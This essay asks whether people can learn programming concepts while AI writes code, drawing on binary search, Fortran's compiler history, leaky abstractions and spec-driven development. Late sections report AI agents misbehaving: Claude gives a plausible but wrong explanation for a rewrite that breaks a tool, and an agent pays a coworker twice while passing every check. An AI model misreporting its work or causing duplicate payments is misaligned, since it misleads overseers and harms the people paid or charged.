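# Can people learn programming concepts while AI writes the code?

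## What it means to learn the concept and leave the implementation to AI

For most of the history of computing, anyone who wanted a new program had to write it in a programming language such as Java or Python, or pay someone who could. Learning to program meant practising writing code until it ran. AI systems now write code from a description in ordinary English, and some people have concluded that a person can study the ideas of computing and leave the code to the machine. An employee of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has advised people to focus on higher-level concepts. Defenders of this view can also cite the precedent of compilers, which translate code into machine code and let programmers stop learning machine code themselves.

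Whether people can learn programming concepts while AI writes the code depends a good deal on what counts as a concept and what counts as an implementation. Here, a concept is an idea that holds across many programs, along with knowing when it applies. An implementation is the code that makes an idea work in one particular program, including how it handles edge cases (unusual inputs, such as an empty list).

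A specification describes what a program must do, not how it does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of customers who want a phone app that filters out annoying calls from call centres. Their wish is only an intention. The specification requires the app to keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it every so many days, check each incoming call against it, and refuse the call if the number is there. The levels below the specification are the algorithm (a step-by-step procedure), the code, the machine instructions, and finally the running machine. The specification determines what counts as correct, so a program that does something else has a bug.

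Abstraction lets people work at one of these levels without looking at the ones beneath. An abstraction is a layer that lets someone use a thing through a simpler description, without knowing how it works inside. For example, a programmer can store a number under the name "price" and never learn where in the computer's memory it sits, though some lower level still has to handle that detail.

Delegation, finally, means having AI write the code, with the person saying what is wanted and accepting the result.

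### Binary search

Someone using binary search to find a name in a printed phone book opens it in the middle, checks whether the name comes earlier or later in the alphabet, and repeats this with the half that could contain it. A million entries shrink to 500,000, then 250,000, and about 20 steps are enough, because halving 1,048,576 twenty times leaves one. Reading from the first page could take a million steps. The concept includes the conditions for using it. The list must be in order, and sorting a jumbled list just to look up one name would take more work than reading straight through it.

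The code keeps two numbers, `low` and `high`, which mark the first and last positions still in play. At each step it finds the middle like this:

`mid = (low + high) / 2`

That is just an average, but it can fail in Java, where an ordinary whole number cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. A larger sum overflows, meaning it wraps round to a negative number. Take a list of 1.5 billion entries, numbered from 0. The first midpoint is 749,999,999. Searches in the lower half work, but if the target is in the upper half, `low` becomes 750,000,000 while `high` stays at 1,499,999,999. Their sum should be 2,249,999,999, but Java stores −2,044,967,297. Half of that is a negative position, which no list has, so the program crashes.

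This happened in Java's standard library, the ready-made code that comes with the language. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) recounts that the faulty line, which Bloch himself had written, sat there for about nine years until it broke somebody's program. The same fault was in *Programming Pearls*, a well-known book by the computer scientist Jon Bentley, who had proved the program correct and then tested it. Only lists of roughly a billion entries or more can trigger the fault, and in the 1980s such lists were inconceivable. One repair is to write `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never goes above `high`. In 2008 Bloch had to correct the repair suggested for two other languages, C and C++.

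So a person can understand binary search well and still miss the fault, because the idea of halving a list doesn't involve the largest number a machine can store. The broken formula and the repaired one are equal in school algebra, so thinking about halving won't reveal the difference. The programmer whose program crashed was relying on what programmers call a leaky abstraction, one that fails to hide a detail it was meant to hide.

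Bentley and Bloch were experts who wrote the code by hand and still missed the fault, so the bug doesn't show that people must write code by hand to be safe. It also complicates the definitions, because the limit on how large a machine number can be matters in a great many programs, which makes it a concept too. Someone who knew about the limit and thought to apply it could have caught the bug from a one-sentence description of the line. Some of what programmers call knowing the details may be knowing many smaller concepts and having the habit of checking for them.

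### Chat assistants and coding agents

In late 2026, people delegate coding to AI in two main ways. A chat assistant answers questions and offers code, which the person must add to the program. A coding agent edits the files and runs commands itself, often taking many steps for each instruction.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how people and a coding agent divide the work. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each instruction set off around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. These percentages are rough because an AI model read the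 transcripts and attributed the decisions. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes the person's remaining work as increasingly reading and checking.

Someone who delegates code to an AI may or may not delegate the concept too. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to make customer lookups faster. The agent finds that the list is sorted, chooses binary search and writes the code. The owner has delegated both the concept and the code. Another owner, who tells the agent to use binary search because the list is sorted, delegates only the code. There is little reason to expect the two owners to learn the same amount.

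### Three versions of the claim

"Learn the concepts, leave the code to AI" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may do nothing for the others.

The most modest version of the claim is that people can get working software without knowing the code. To test it, researchers can give agents to people with no programming training and check whether the resulting software does the job, and whether it still does months later on inputs that nobody had tried. The later check is harder to do but matters because bugs can stay hidden for years, as one in Java's binary search did for nine. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the transcript contained firm evidence such as passing tests, but could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

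A more ambitious version of the claim is that people who delegate the code learn the concepts as well as people who write it. The shop owner's fast lookup is not evidence for this, since the software might work well even if its owner learned nothing. Testing the claim requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to write code or delegate it, then tests both groups on the concepts without AI. What the second group delegates matters a lot. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) describes a student who delegates the arithmetic and concentrates on explaining why an equation applies. That student is still practising the concept, but one who has the tool solve the whole exercise may be practising nothing. Poor results from students who delegate everything would therefore not refute the advice to learn concepts.

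The boldest version of this claim is that people will never need implementation knowledge. No experiment can settle a "never", but it would help to track how often something goes wrong that AI cannot fix and a person who knows the code can, and whether that number is falling. *Programming, Fluency, and AI* (Loukides, 2024) supplies one case. While analysing data with pandas, a Python library for handling tables, Loukides asked a model for one line of code at a time. Every answer was correct, but Loukides still got stuck for not asking about a function called `reset_index()`, which is hard to ask about without knowing it exists. The case is weaker evidence now than it was in 2024, because a second model produced a better answer when given the whole problem at once, and people now routinely give agents whole problems. Obscure faults would be better tests than the overflow bug, which is famous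 and which a current model would very probably recognise.

### Testing what people understand

Researchers use several kinds of test, and a person can pass one and fail another. Binary search again provides the examples.

| Kind of test | Example |
|---|---|
| Concept question | The list doubles in length. How many more steps does the search need? (One.) |
| Code reading | Here is the code. What does it return if the target is missing? |
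| Debugging | The search crashes on a list of 1.5 billion entries. Which line is at fault, and why? |
| Extending a program | Change the code so that it finds the first of several identical entries. |
| Delayed recall | Two days later, without the code: how did your program mark the middle of the list? |

Someone who knows only the concept will get the top row right and may fail all the others, so a study's result can depend on which test it uses. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) used concept, code-reading and debugging questions. They left out code writing, reasoning that people can easily fix syntax errors (mistakes in a programming language's grammar) with an AI query or a web search. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked people about the code they had just produced, then had them extend it without an agent. They distinguish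 understanding one's own program from learning skills that carry over to other programs, which is called transfer. Transfer is closer to the promised benefit of learning concepts. Someone who forgets the names used in last week's program has lost some implementation detail but may still understand the concepts.

The timing of a test also matters. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports results from the same kind of quiz given immediately after the work and again 48 hours later, so readers can distinguish what people never learned from what they forgot. Retention is what people still know after a delay, without help.

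None of these tests measures whether the person finished the original task. Psychologists have long distinguished learning from performance. *Learning versus performance* (2015), a research review, calls performance during practice "often an unreliable index" of lasting learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which roughly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some with unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4. Access raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, the students who had been given access scored 17% lower than those who had not.

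AI help does not always have this effect. *AI to Learn 2.0* also cites a study in which physics undergraduates who used an AI tutor built for their lessons scored higher on a test straight afterwards than classmates in an active-learning class. *Clearing the Fog of War* (2026) reports that Gardella and colleagues found students did better on a programming task with the AI tool Copilot than with a human partner, but found no significant difference when each student took a test alone a week later.

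### Reading Cohen's d

One study's quiz has 27 points and another's has 12 questions, so researchers often convert a gap between groups to a common scale. Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who had worked without AI scored 4.15 points higher out of 27 than people who had worked with it. That gap was roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738), which implies a standard deviation of about 5.6 points.

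Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends a more intuitive way to read d, as the chance that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0 means a 50% chance. A d of 0.738 means that someone who worked without AI has about a 70% chance of outscoring an AI user. That is a substantial gap, but the AI user still scores higher in about three in ten pairings.

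By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that Jacob Cohen, the statistician who proposed these labels, admitted they were arbitrary. The uncertainty around a value often matters more than its label. For Shen and Tamkin's study, with 26 people in each group, a standard approximation gives a plausible range for d of about 0.2 to 1.3, from small to well above large.

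A finding of no difference is also hard to interpret when the sample is small. White and colleagues had 20 students read short pieces of Java with and without a chat assistant, and found no evidence that it improved comprehension. They calculated that an experiment of that size could reliably detect only effects of about 0.66 or more, and most students scored near the maximum with or without the assistant. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate benefit or harm. This makes it hard to show that people who delegate the coding learn concepts as well as people who write code, because ruling out a gap of 0.2 takes a much larger experiment than finding one of 0.8.

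## How compilers let programmers stop learning machine code

Almost everyone who programmed a computer before 1954 wrote either machine code, the numbered instructions that a processor carries out, or assembly language, which gives those instructions short names. Each instruction did very little, such as copying a number out of a memory cell or adding another number to it. Programmers had to split a formula into many such steps, choose a cell for every intermediate result, and work out the address of each table entry. John Backus, who led the IBM team that built Fortran, called this a "black art" in a 1978 talk, printed as *Transcript of Presentation*. Each programmer had their own tricks for fitting programs into tiny memories.

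Some programs already automated parts of this work, but they had a poor reputation. They slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten, as Backus recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981). Most computers of the time had no circuits for arithmetic on decimals and spent most of their time in slow routines that did it instead, so inefficient code elsewhere made little difference. IBM's next large machine, the 704, would have those circuits, so inefficient code would slow it noticeably. Programmers had concluded from this that nobody could automate the writing of efficient code.

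Backus proposed trying anyway in late 1953, largely because of the cost of programming. A computer centre usually spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time. Under his plan, people would write something close to algebra, and a program called a compiler would translate it into machine code. The team thought the language was the easy part. They worried about speed, because Backus believed customers might reject a system whose programs ran half as fast as handwritten ones. Customers mostly didn't believe the team's claims about speed. The team also told them the compiler would be ready in about six months, and kept giving that estimate for two years.

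### What changed programmers' minds

IBM shipped the Fortran compiler in April 1957. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes one early job. After a one-day course and some time with the manual, a programmer wrote 47 Fortran statements in four hours, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging, and that the program wouldn't have run appreciably faster.

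The team warned that a single case chosen by a system's own makers is seldom a good measure. In *Automatic Programming* (1958), Backus later reported an average of seven instructions per statement, not counting ready-made routines, compared with 21 in the showcase job. A contract-programming firm that kept careful records found that a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with Fortran. In *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, George Ryckman recounted that his group at General Motors, a customer, found that programming effort fell by a factor of five to ten and total cost by a factor of 2½. Those savings soon became hard to measure because people started writing bigger programs.

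Fortran accounted for 40% of the work on General Motors' IBM 704 within eight months. By late 1958, reports from users suggested that it was producing more than half of the instructions for the 66 machines equipped to use it. Some programmers held out. JAN Lee, who chaired the session where Backus spoke in 1978, admitted to still resisting Fortran in 1959.

These figures measure cost, speed or use, and none comes from a test of what Fortran programmers understood. They therefore support only the weakest version of the claim, that people can get working software without knowing the layer below.

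### What a compiler does

One of the examples that Backus and colleagues give is a formula for solving a quadratic equation:

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

Here `**` means "to the power of" and `SQRTF` takes a square root. If A is 1, B is −6 and C is 8, the answer is 4.

The compiler first reads the statement and works out the order of operations from the brackets and the usual rules of algebra. Because `B/2.0` appears twice, the compiler then arranges for the translated program to calculate it once and keep the result. The steps are roughly as follows, with results in parentheses: halve B (−3), square that (9), multiply A by C (8), subtract (1), take the square root (1), subtract the halved B (4), and divide by A (4).

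Tables and loops are harder to compile efficiently. A program can calculate the address of a table entry from its row and column numbers, but this takes a multiplication each time. Most people coding by hand instead added a fixed amount to the previous address, which was quicker. The compiler had to analyse the structure of the whole program to recognise when that shortcut was safe.

The compiler also had to fit its output to the machine. The 704 had only three index registers, small stores that keep track of a position in a table. The early stages of the compiler produced code that could use any number of them. A later stage simulated the program to estimate how often each part would run, and the next assigned the three real registers so that data moved in and out of them as little as possible. The last stage translated the program into binary and added library routines such as the square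 root.

So Fortran programmers gave up a great deal of bookkeeping, but they still supplied the algorithm as well as the specification. They had to know the quadratic formula, decide what to repeat and say when to stop. The shop owner who asks an agent to make customer lookups faster hands over the algorithm too.

### Why programmers could stop reading the output

A Fortran statement has a defined meaning. With those values of A, B and C, the formula gives 4, and any machine instructions that give something else are wrong. The compiler can rearrange the work as long as it preserves the meaning. Backus remembered the team that built the first compiler seeing code so unlike the original that they suspected an error, then studying it and realising that it was correct. They could tell because the original statements had a defined meaning to check the code against.

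Trust in the compiler also depended on faults being rare, and at first they weren't. Ryckman recalled "many translation errors" and said users scanned the machine code for sport, to "marvel at the Translator or question its sanity". Through the summer of 1957, IBM received telegrams and phone calls about bugs from all over the country. The team tracked down each fault and sent the correction to every installation. A bug found by one customer was therefore fixed for all of them, whereas correcting a mistake in hand-written machine code helps only one program.

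Finally, people kept and edited the Fortran instead of the machine code. The programmer with the 47 statements got a wrong answer on the first run, traced it to one statement, rewrote the statement and compiled again, without consulting a printout of the machine's memory. Anyone who had patched the machine code instead would have lost the patch at the next compilation. The separation between Fortran and machine code took a while to become complete. IBM planned an option to output the translated program in a form that people could alter, and a later version, Fortran III, let them mix machine instructions with their Fortran. Fortran III went to only about 20 installations and, because it depended on the 704, went out of use with that machine.

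These conditions will matter again for the comparison between compilers and language models.

### The law of leaky abstractions

Even the plans for Fortran called for programmers to know a little about how the compiler worked. The 1954 proposal advised writing `a*b*c` as `(a*b)*c` if `a*b` appeared in several places, because otherwise the compiler might not detect the repetition and would do the multiplication again. The brackets make no difference in algebra, so only someone who knew how the compiler looked for repetition would have a reason to add them.

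In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), an essay on the blog Joel on Software, the programmer Joel Spolsky wrote that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." One of his examples is SQL, a language in which people describe the data they want and the database determines how to find it. On some databases, asking for records where a=b, b=c and a=c was dramatically faster than asking for a=b and b=c, although the third condition follows from the other two and doesn't change the results. Programmers with the slow version had to learn how the database ran the query, which SQL was supposed to hide.

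Spolsky concluded that "the abstractions save us time working, but they don't save us time learning." A trainee could start with the convenient tools, but would eventually run into a problem that made no sense without knowledge of the layer below, and would have to learn that layer anyway.

Michael Tsai objected in *Leaky Abstractions* (2002) that an abstraction is an idea, like a specification, and so can't fail. In his view, either the implementation is wrong or the programmer chose an abstraction that didn't suit the purpose. The objection is partly about wording, but it helps explain compilers. A programming language normally defines what result a program should produce, but not how long it should take. A compiler can therefore follow that definition exactly and still produce a program that is too slow to use. The compiler also correctly translated the faulty line in Java's binary search,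 because Java defines what happens when a sum overflows.

I would be a mistake to infer that every leak matters equally, and Spolsky's law gives no rate.

 Some cost nobody anything, and others make a program many times slower.

### Reading a grid by row or by column

Another of Spolsky's examples is a program that reads through a large grid of numbers. Suppose the grid has a million rows and 80 columns, each number takes up 8 bytes, and a program in C adds them all up:

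```
for (r = 0; r < 1000000; r++)
    for (c = 0; c < 80; c++)
        total += grid[r][c];
```

This goes along each row before starting the next. Swapping the two `for` lines makes it go down each column instead. Either way, the program adds the same 80 million numbers and gets the same total, apart from rounding differences.

The difference comes from how the processor gets the numbers. Main memory is slow, so the processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When it needs a number that isn't in the cache, it fetches a whole block, called a cache line. A line is typically 64 bytes long, which is enough for eight of these numbers. C stores a grid row by row, so a program that reads along the rows uses all eight numbers in each line before it needs the next line, and reads the whole grid in 10 million fetches.

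A program that reads down the columns jumps 640 bytes from one number to the next, because each row is 80 × 8 bytes long. Each fetch brings in a line of eight numbers, but the program uses only one of them right away. It could use the other seven for the next few columns, but by the bottom of the first column it has fetched a million lines, or 64 megabytes, and a 32-megabyte cache has already discarded the early ones. The program therefore makes 80 million fetches, eight times as many as it would reading along the rows.

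According to *A queue of page faults* (2014), fetching a number from main memory takes at least 100 times as long as finding it in the fastest cache. If a fetch from main memory takes 100 units of time and reading a number already in the cache takes 1, reading by row takes 1.07 billion units and reading by column takes 8 billion, about seven and a half times as long. Real processors also predict what data a program will need and fetch it early, so a measured ratio would differ.

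A small test wouldn't reveal the problem, because with 100 rows the whole grid fits in the cache and both versions need 1,000 fetches. Programmers also can't count on the compiler to swap the loops. Adding decimals in a different order can change the last digits of the total, so a compiler that has to preserve the program's meaning will usually keep the original order.

Programmers can avoid this without reading machine code. The University of Alaska Fairbanks lecture *Memory Speed and 2D Arrays* teaches them to make the innermost loop follow numbers that sit next to each other in memory. That is a concept by the definition used here, since it holds across many programs. Which numbers sit next to each other is a detail of the language. Fortran stores grids by column, so a programmer who copies the fast C loops into Fortran unchanged gets the slow version.

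### The argument over teaching Java first

Later languages hid more of the machine. C programmers work with pointers, which hold memory addresses, and they must request memory and release it afterward. Java does most of this for them. Many universities adopted Java for their first programming courses, and by the mid-2000s some teachers and employers were complaining that graduates no longer understood memory. Engineers now also bring up this loss when they talk about AI.

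In *The Perils of JavaSchools* (2005), Spolsky made the employer's case for teaching pointers and recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. He conceded that 90% of new code doesn't need pointers and that they are dangerous in finished products, but said that people who work on operating systems need them. He also argued that pointers and recursion train people to think at several levels of abstraction at once, and that courses in them weed out students who can't.

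Those last two arguments need separating. If hard courses mostly weed people out, their graduates may be good programmers because they were already capable, and learning about pointers may not have taught them anything they use. Spolsky's evidence is his experience of hiring, which can't distinguish between the two. He also raises the comparison with Latin, which people used to defend as training for the mind, but never really answers it.

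Tim Bray, another programmer, partly agreed. In *Spolsky Recursion* (2005), Bray accepted that people need C to appreciate Java, but pointed out that Java programmers use recursion all the time, so a student who learns Java without it has been taught poorly. Bray also guessed that Java might be good for teaching concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once, because the details it hides there aren't essential. On this view, hiding some details can leave room to teach a harder concept.

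Robert Dewar and Edmond Schonberg, long-time professors at New York University, reported in *Computer Science Education* (2008) that students who began with Java did worse in later courses on systems and computer architecture. They also ran a company that sold tools for Ada, a rival language, and said it struggled to find qualified applicants. Dewar later put more of the blame on Java's graphical libraries, which he said let students "cobble together code without understanding the underlying source code" (quoted by the teachers' association CSTA in *Clarifying the Dewar and Schonberg Article*).

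The two had no data when people asked for it, as Dewar acknowledged in *CS Education in the U.S.*, a published debate with Owen Astrachan. Dewar instead cited hundreds of supportive emails, many from employers who couldn't find competent graduates. But employers who write in about an article on bad graduates are not a representative sample.

Astrachan taught at Duke, which Spolsky had named as a school that went all-Java. Astrachan replied that Duke had kept the assignments it used with C++, a language descended from C, and had switched because Java left more time for algorithms by reducing the time spent deciphering error messages. Astrachan added that students also took computer science on the way to law, medicine or biology, and compared them to premedical students, who aren't expected to be able to remove an appendix. Astrachan offered no test results either.

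The drop that Dewar and Schonberg saw in systems courses is believable, since those courses build on knowledge of details that Java hides. But the drop doesn't show that Java made students worse programmers in general. Dewar and Schonberg also reported that mathematics requirements were shrinking over the same years, and nobody in the dispute had compared similar students who started with different languages.

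### Who still needed the lower layer

Some people still needed to understand machine code. Somebody has to write the compilers, and operating systems and some debugging still depend on people who understand memory addresses in detail. Dewar tells of a programmer who investigated why a customer's program had crashed by translating the raw contents of its memory back into assembly language. A new hire with a computer science degree said, "Oh yes, assembly language, I've heard of that," and was amazed that the method worked. The older programmer's degree was in music. Dewar told the story to criticize modern degrees, but it also suggests that people can learn low-level programming without studying it at university.

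Many other Fortran users had never known machine code. General Motors had 15 to 20 full-time programmers before Fortran arrived, and then trained engineers and scientists from other groups to write their own programs. Backus came to think that Fortran and its successors hid too little of the machine, and complained that they "keep our noses pressed in the dirt of address computation" when programmers should be thinking about the overall result.

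A few facts about the machine were still useful to ordinary programmers, such as that whole numbers have a largest value and that the processor fetches data from memory in blocks. These facts take far less time to learn than assembly language, but they are harder to use than to learn. For example, a program that reads a grid in the wrong order gives the right answer slowly and produces no error message, so someone has to suspect that it could be faster.

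## Whether a prompt is to code what code is to machine code

Compilers let most programmers stop reading machine code, and some people expect language models to let them stop reading code too. Vivek Haldar argued in *LLMs are compilers*, a blog post from around early 2023, when models were much weaker, that a language model is a compiler that translates English into a programming language such as C++ or Java. Haldar cited a study in which Copilot solved half of a set of introductory programming problems from their descriptions alone, and 60% of the rest once someone reworded the descriptions, or about 80% in total. Haldar expected mistakes to become so rare that programmers would never need to look at the code. Some already treated it like compiler output, in that they tended to adjust the prompt or write the code from scratch instead of debugging it when a tool gave them wrong code.

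Anil Dash's *Coding agents as the new compilers* (2026) puts less emphasis on the model. Dash describes teams that write specifications, give their agents the background they need and run tests on the result, including human tests that a named person is accountable for. The people directing the work then don't inspect the code. Dash remembers older programmers who checked the assembly language their tools produced until they came to trust the tools. Writing elegant Python may become like hand-tuning assembly, which people still pay for in a few special cases. Programmers could then think more about the problem they are solving and the people they are solving it for.

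In Dash's version of the analogy, the language model, the specification and the tests together only have to be dependable enough that reading the code is a poor use of someone's time. The model doesn't have to resemble a compiler in every respect.

### The same prompt can produce different programs

Haldar's critics most often reply that compilers are deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) and language models aren't. The security company Trail of Bits develops this objection in a December 2025 essay, *Can chatbots craft correct code?* A model asked twice to add error handling to a function might add input checks the first time and only log the errors the second, whereas a compiler has to preserve what the program means.

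The essay's examples are mostly about meaning, though. The writer asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds 1 to a whole number into Python, and all three gave the same answer. The writer objected that Python's whole numbers can grow without limit, while C doesn't define what happens when a sum exceeds the largest number that fits. It isn't clear that the models were wrong, because C allows any result there, including a larger number. The same translation from Java would change the function's meaning, because Java defines the result. For the C function, only the original programmer could say what should happen at the limit.

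The essay also describes a more worrying case, in which Vendetect, the writer's tool for finding plagiarised code, crashed when a developer ran it. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function, rewrote the function and submitted the change with a detailed explanation. The change stopped the crash but also stopped the tool from producing results. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which macOS treats as the same name by default. The writer had found Claude's explanation plausible, and discovered it was wrong by running the tool and its tests.

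Haldar replies in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Caches behave unpredictably, and a program's threads (parts that run at the same time) can carry out their steps in a different order on every run. Programmers cope by constraining the parts and checking the results. Haldar thinks they can treat a model the same way, with detailed specifications, tests and corrections when something fails. Programming suits this approach because anyone can run the code and compare the outcome with what they intended.

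That is a good answer to the complaint about varying output, and it fits the Vendetect case, where tests exposed the bad rewrite. But it works only if people have something definite to check against. Haldar's list includes garbage collection, in which a language reclaims memory that a program has finished with. Collection can happen at almost any moment but must never reclaim memory the program still needs, and the people who build garbage collectors can test for that. Anyone checking AI-written code needs an equally definite statement of what the code should do.

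### English leaves the meaning open

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) doubted that ordinary language could provide such a statement. In a short note, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he responded to people who blamed the difficulty of programming on formal symbols and hoped for machines that would understand plain speech. He argued that giving the machine more of the work doesn't necessarily leave less for the person, because the two also have to communicate, and changing how they do so can add work for both. Formal symbols let schoolchildren do what once took genius, and their few simple rules exclude a great deal of nonsense, whereas in ordinary language people easily make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious."

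Dijkstra guessed that if computers had only ever accepted ordinary language, computer scientists would have spent most of their effort working back from it to a well-defined formal system. He also suspected that machines programmed in plain speech would be as hard to build as to use. People have since built such machines, but his argument about using them applies even to a model that never makes a mistake.

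*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks a model to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. Models typically write code that keeps one copy, so a person who wanted the shorter list gets a program that runs without errors but returns the wrong list.

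Defenders of programming in English can reply that most details don't need to be stated. CodeSpeak's *Spec-Driven Code Evolution*, which documents a tool for generating code from English, starts from the premise that programmers used to spell out many details only because machines couldn't infer them. And where a request is ambiguous, the machine can ask. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the gain is large. However, TiCoder can only ask about choices on which the candidates differ, so it won't ask about a bad assumption that they all share.

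### A payment that times out

Suppose the owner of an online shop gives a coding agent this prompt: "charge the customer, and retry if the request times out". A request times out when no reply arrives within a set period. This short program does what the prompt asks:

```
def pay(order):
    try:
        charge(order.customer, order.amount)
    except Timeout:
        charge(order.customer, order.amount)
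```

The last line runs only if the first charge gets no reply. So does the last line of this program, which also does what the prompt asks:

```
def pay(order):
    try:
        charge(order.customer, order.amount, key=order.id)
    except Timeout:
        charge(order.customer, order.amount, key=order.id)
```

The programs differ only in the key, a label that goes to the payment company with each request. Both would pass a simple test in which a stand-in for the payment company times out on the first request, without taking any money, and accepts the second. The test then checks that a customer who owes $20 has paid $20.

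But a request can also time out after the payment company has taken the money, if the company's reply gets lost on the way back. The shop's program receives nothing in either case, so it can't tell which one happened.

| What happened to the first request | Retry without a key | Retry with a key |
|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | One charge | One charge |
| It went through, but the reply got lost | Two charges | One charge |

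If the shop takes 10,000 payments and 1% of them time out after the money has moved, the program without a key charges 100 customers twice. At $20 each, the shop owes them $2,000. The owner probably wouldn't find the fault by testing the program, because ten payments in a row would all go through normally about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904).

The owner needed the concept of idempotency. *Advanced error handling*, part of the payment company Stripe's documentation, defines an idempotent operation as one that can be repeated without changing the result beyond the first try. Setting an alarm for seven o'clock is idempotent. Charging a card isn't, but sending an idempotency key with the request makes the charge behave as if it were. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company saves the outcome of the first request with a given key and returns it to any later request with the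 same key. The retry therefore gets a copy of the lost reply, and the card isn't charged again. An owner who knew this could ask for at most one charge per order, with each order having its own idempotency key that is reused on every attempt.

The owner could then confirm the main point without reading the code, by asking for a test in which the stand-in takes the money, saves the key and then times out. The program without a key fails that test, because the customer has paid $40. A program that makes a new key for each attempt also fails, though a person skimming the code for the word "idempotency" might well approve it.

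This test would miss other mistakes. If the agent built the key from the customer's name and the amount, a customer who bought the same $20 item twice would pay for it once. Only a test with two orders would reveal that. Payment companies also delete old keys. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that a draft internet standard lets each company decide how long to keep them, but doesn't explain how a shop should confirm that its retries fit within that time. Someone has to find the longest possible delay before a retry and compare it with how long the company keeps its keys.

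Often the owner wouldn't need to know any of this. Stripe's libraries can generate keys and retry automatically, as an ordinary abstraction would. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes an AI agent that attached a key to a social media post from the start, so it could safely retry without checking whether the first attempt had worked. In another of the paper's cases, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post, got a timeout, and checked the account's recent posts before publishing again. But the original post was only delayed, so both appeared.

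*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes the closest parallel to the shop. Claude Sonnet 5 was told to send $200 to each of eight coworkers, and the test was set up so that the first payment would go through but return an error. In one run, the agent looked up its payments, saw that the money had arrived and moved on to the other seven people. In another, it paid the first coworker again. Both runs passed all eleven checks for the task, because none tested for extra payments. The agent was making payments itself, not writing a program to make them, but the mistake is the same.

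Retrying is a standard way to build on unreliable parts, as when programs resend messages that a network has lost. Haldar is right that engineers can make this dependable, but someone first has to realise that the sender can't tell a lost reply from a lost request.

### Non-determinism and undefined meaning

Making the model deterministic wouldn't have helped the shop owner, because the same prompt could then have given the program without a key every time. Compilers don't have to be deterministic. Avik Das (2025), who has been writing a compiler for over a decade, notes that compilers can vary in how they optimise a program, and that programmers accept this as long as the program's meaning stays the same.

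A prompt's lack of a defined meaning therefore matters more than non-determinism. When a Java program gives a surprising sum, anyone can check the definition of Java to find out whether the program or the compiler is at fault. The shop owner obviously didn't want to charge anyone twice and could fairly call the result a bug. But neither the prompt nor the simple test forbids double charges, so nobody would find out until a customer complained.

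Non-determinism causes the most harm where the prompt's meaning is open. An owner who regenerated the program every month from the same prompt could get a version with the key in June and one without it in July. If the specification settled every result, versions could still differ in speed, but they would either all charge people correctly or all make the same mistake.

### Keeping the specification instead of the code

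Das's main objection is that people keep the AI-written code rather than the prompts. To fix a bug, they usually give the model the existing code and ask for a change. The code then becomes the authoritative version of the program, and the original prompts no longer describe it. Das compares this to storing a compiler's output and editing that. Someone who discards AI-written code also loses every decision that nobody wrote down, whereas Fortran programmers lost nothing by discarding the machine code.

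The obvious reply is to write the decisions down and regenerate the code from them. Several companies built tools for this in 2025 and 2026 under the name spec-driven development. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) sorts the practice into three levels. In spec-first work, people write a specification for a task and may drop it afterwards. In spec-anchored work, they keep it and update it as the software changes. In spec-as-source work, they edit only the specification, never the code. This is the only level at which the specification replaces code as what people write, as Fortran replaced machine code.

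Böckeler tried three of the tools. Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit seemed to be spec-first in practice. Kiro expanded one small bug into four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria, and Spec Kit produced so many repetitive documents that Böckeler would rather have reviewed code. Tessl was experimenting with spec-as-source and marked its generated files with a warning not to edit them. But when Böckeler ran it several times on the same specification, the code differed between runs. Making the specification more detailed made the results more repeatable, and reminded Böckeler how hard it is to write a complete one.

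In GitHub's *Spec-driven development*, a developer describes writing a small application in Markdown, a plain-text format, and having Copilot "compile" it into the programming language Go. The method worked for several months, although writing the English was sometimes harder than writing Go. But the developer had Copilot update the existing application each time and had not yet tried deleting the Go code and regenerating it from the Markdown, so it is unclear how much of the program existed only in the Go code.

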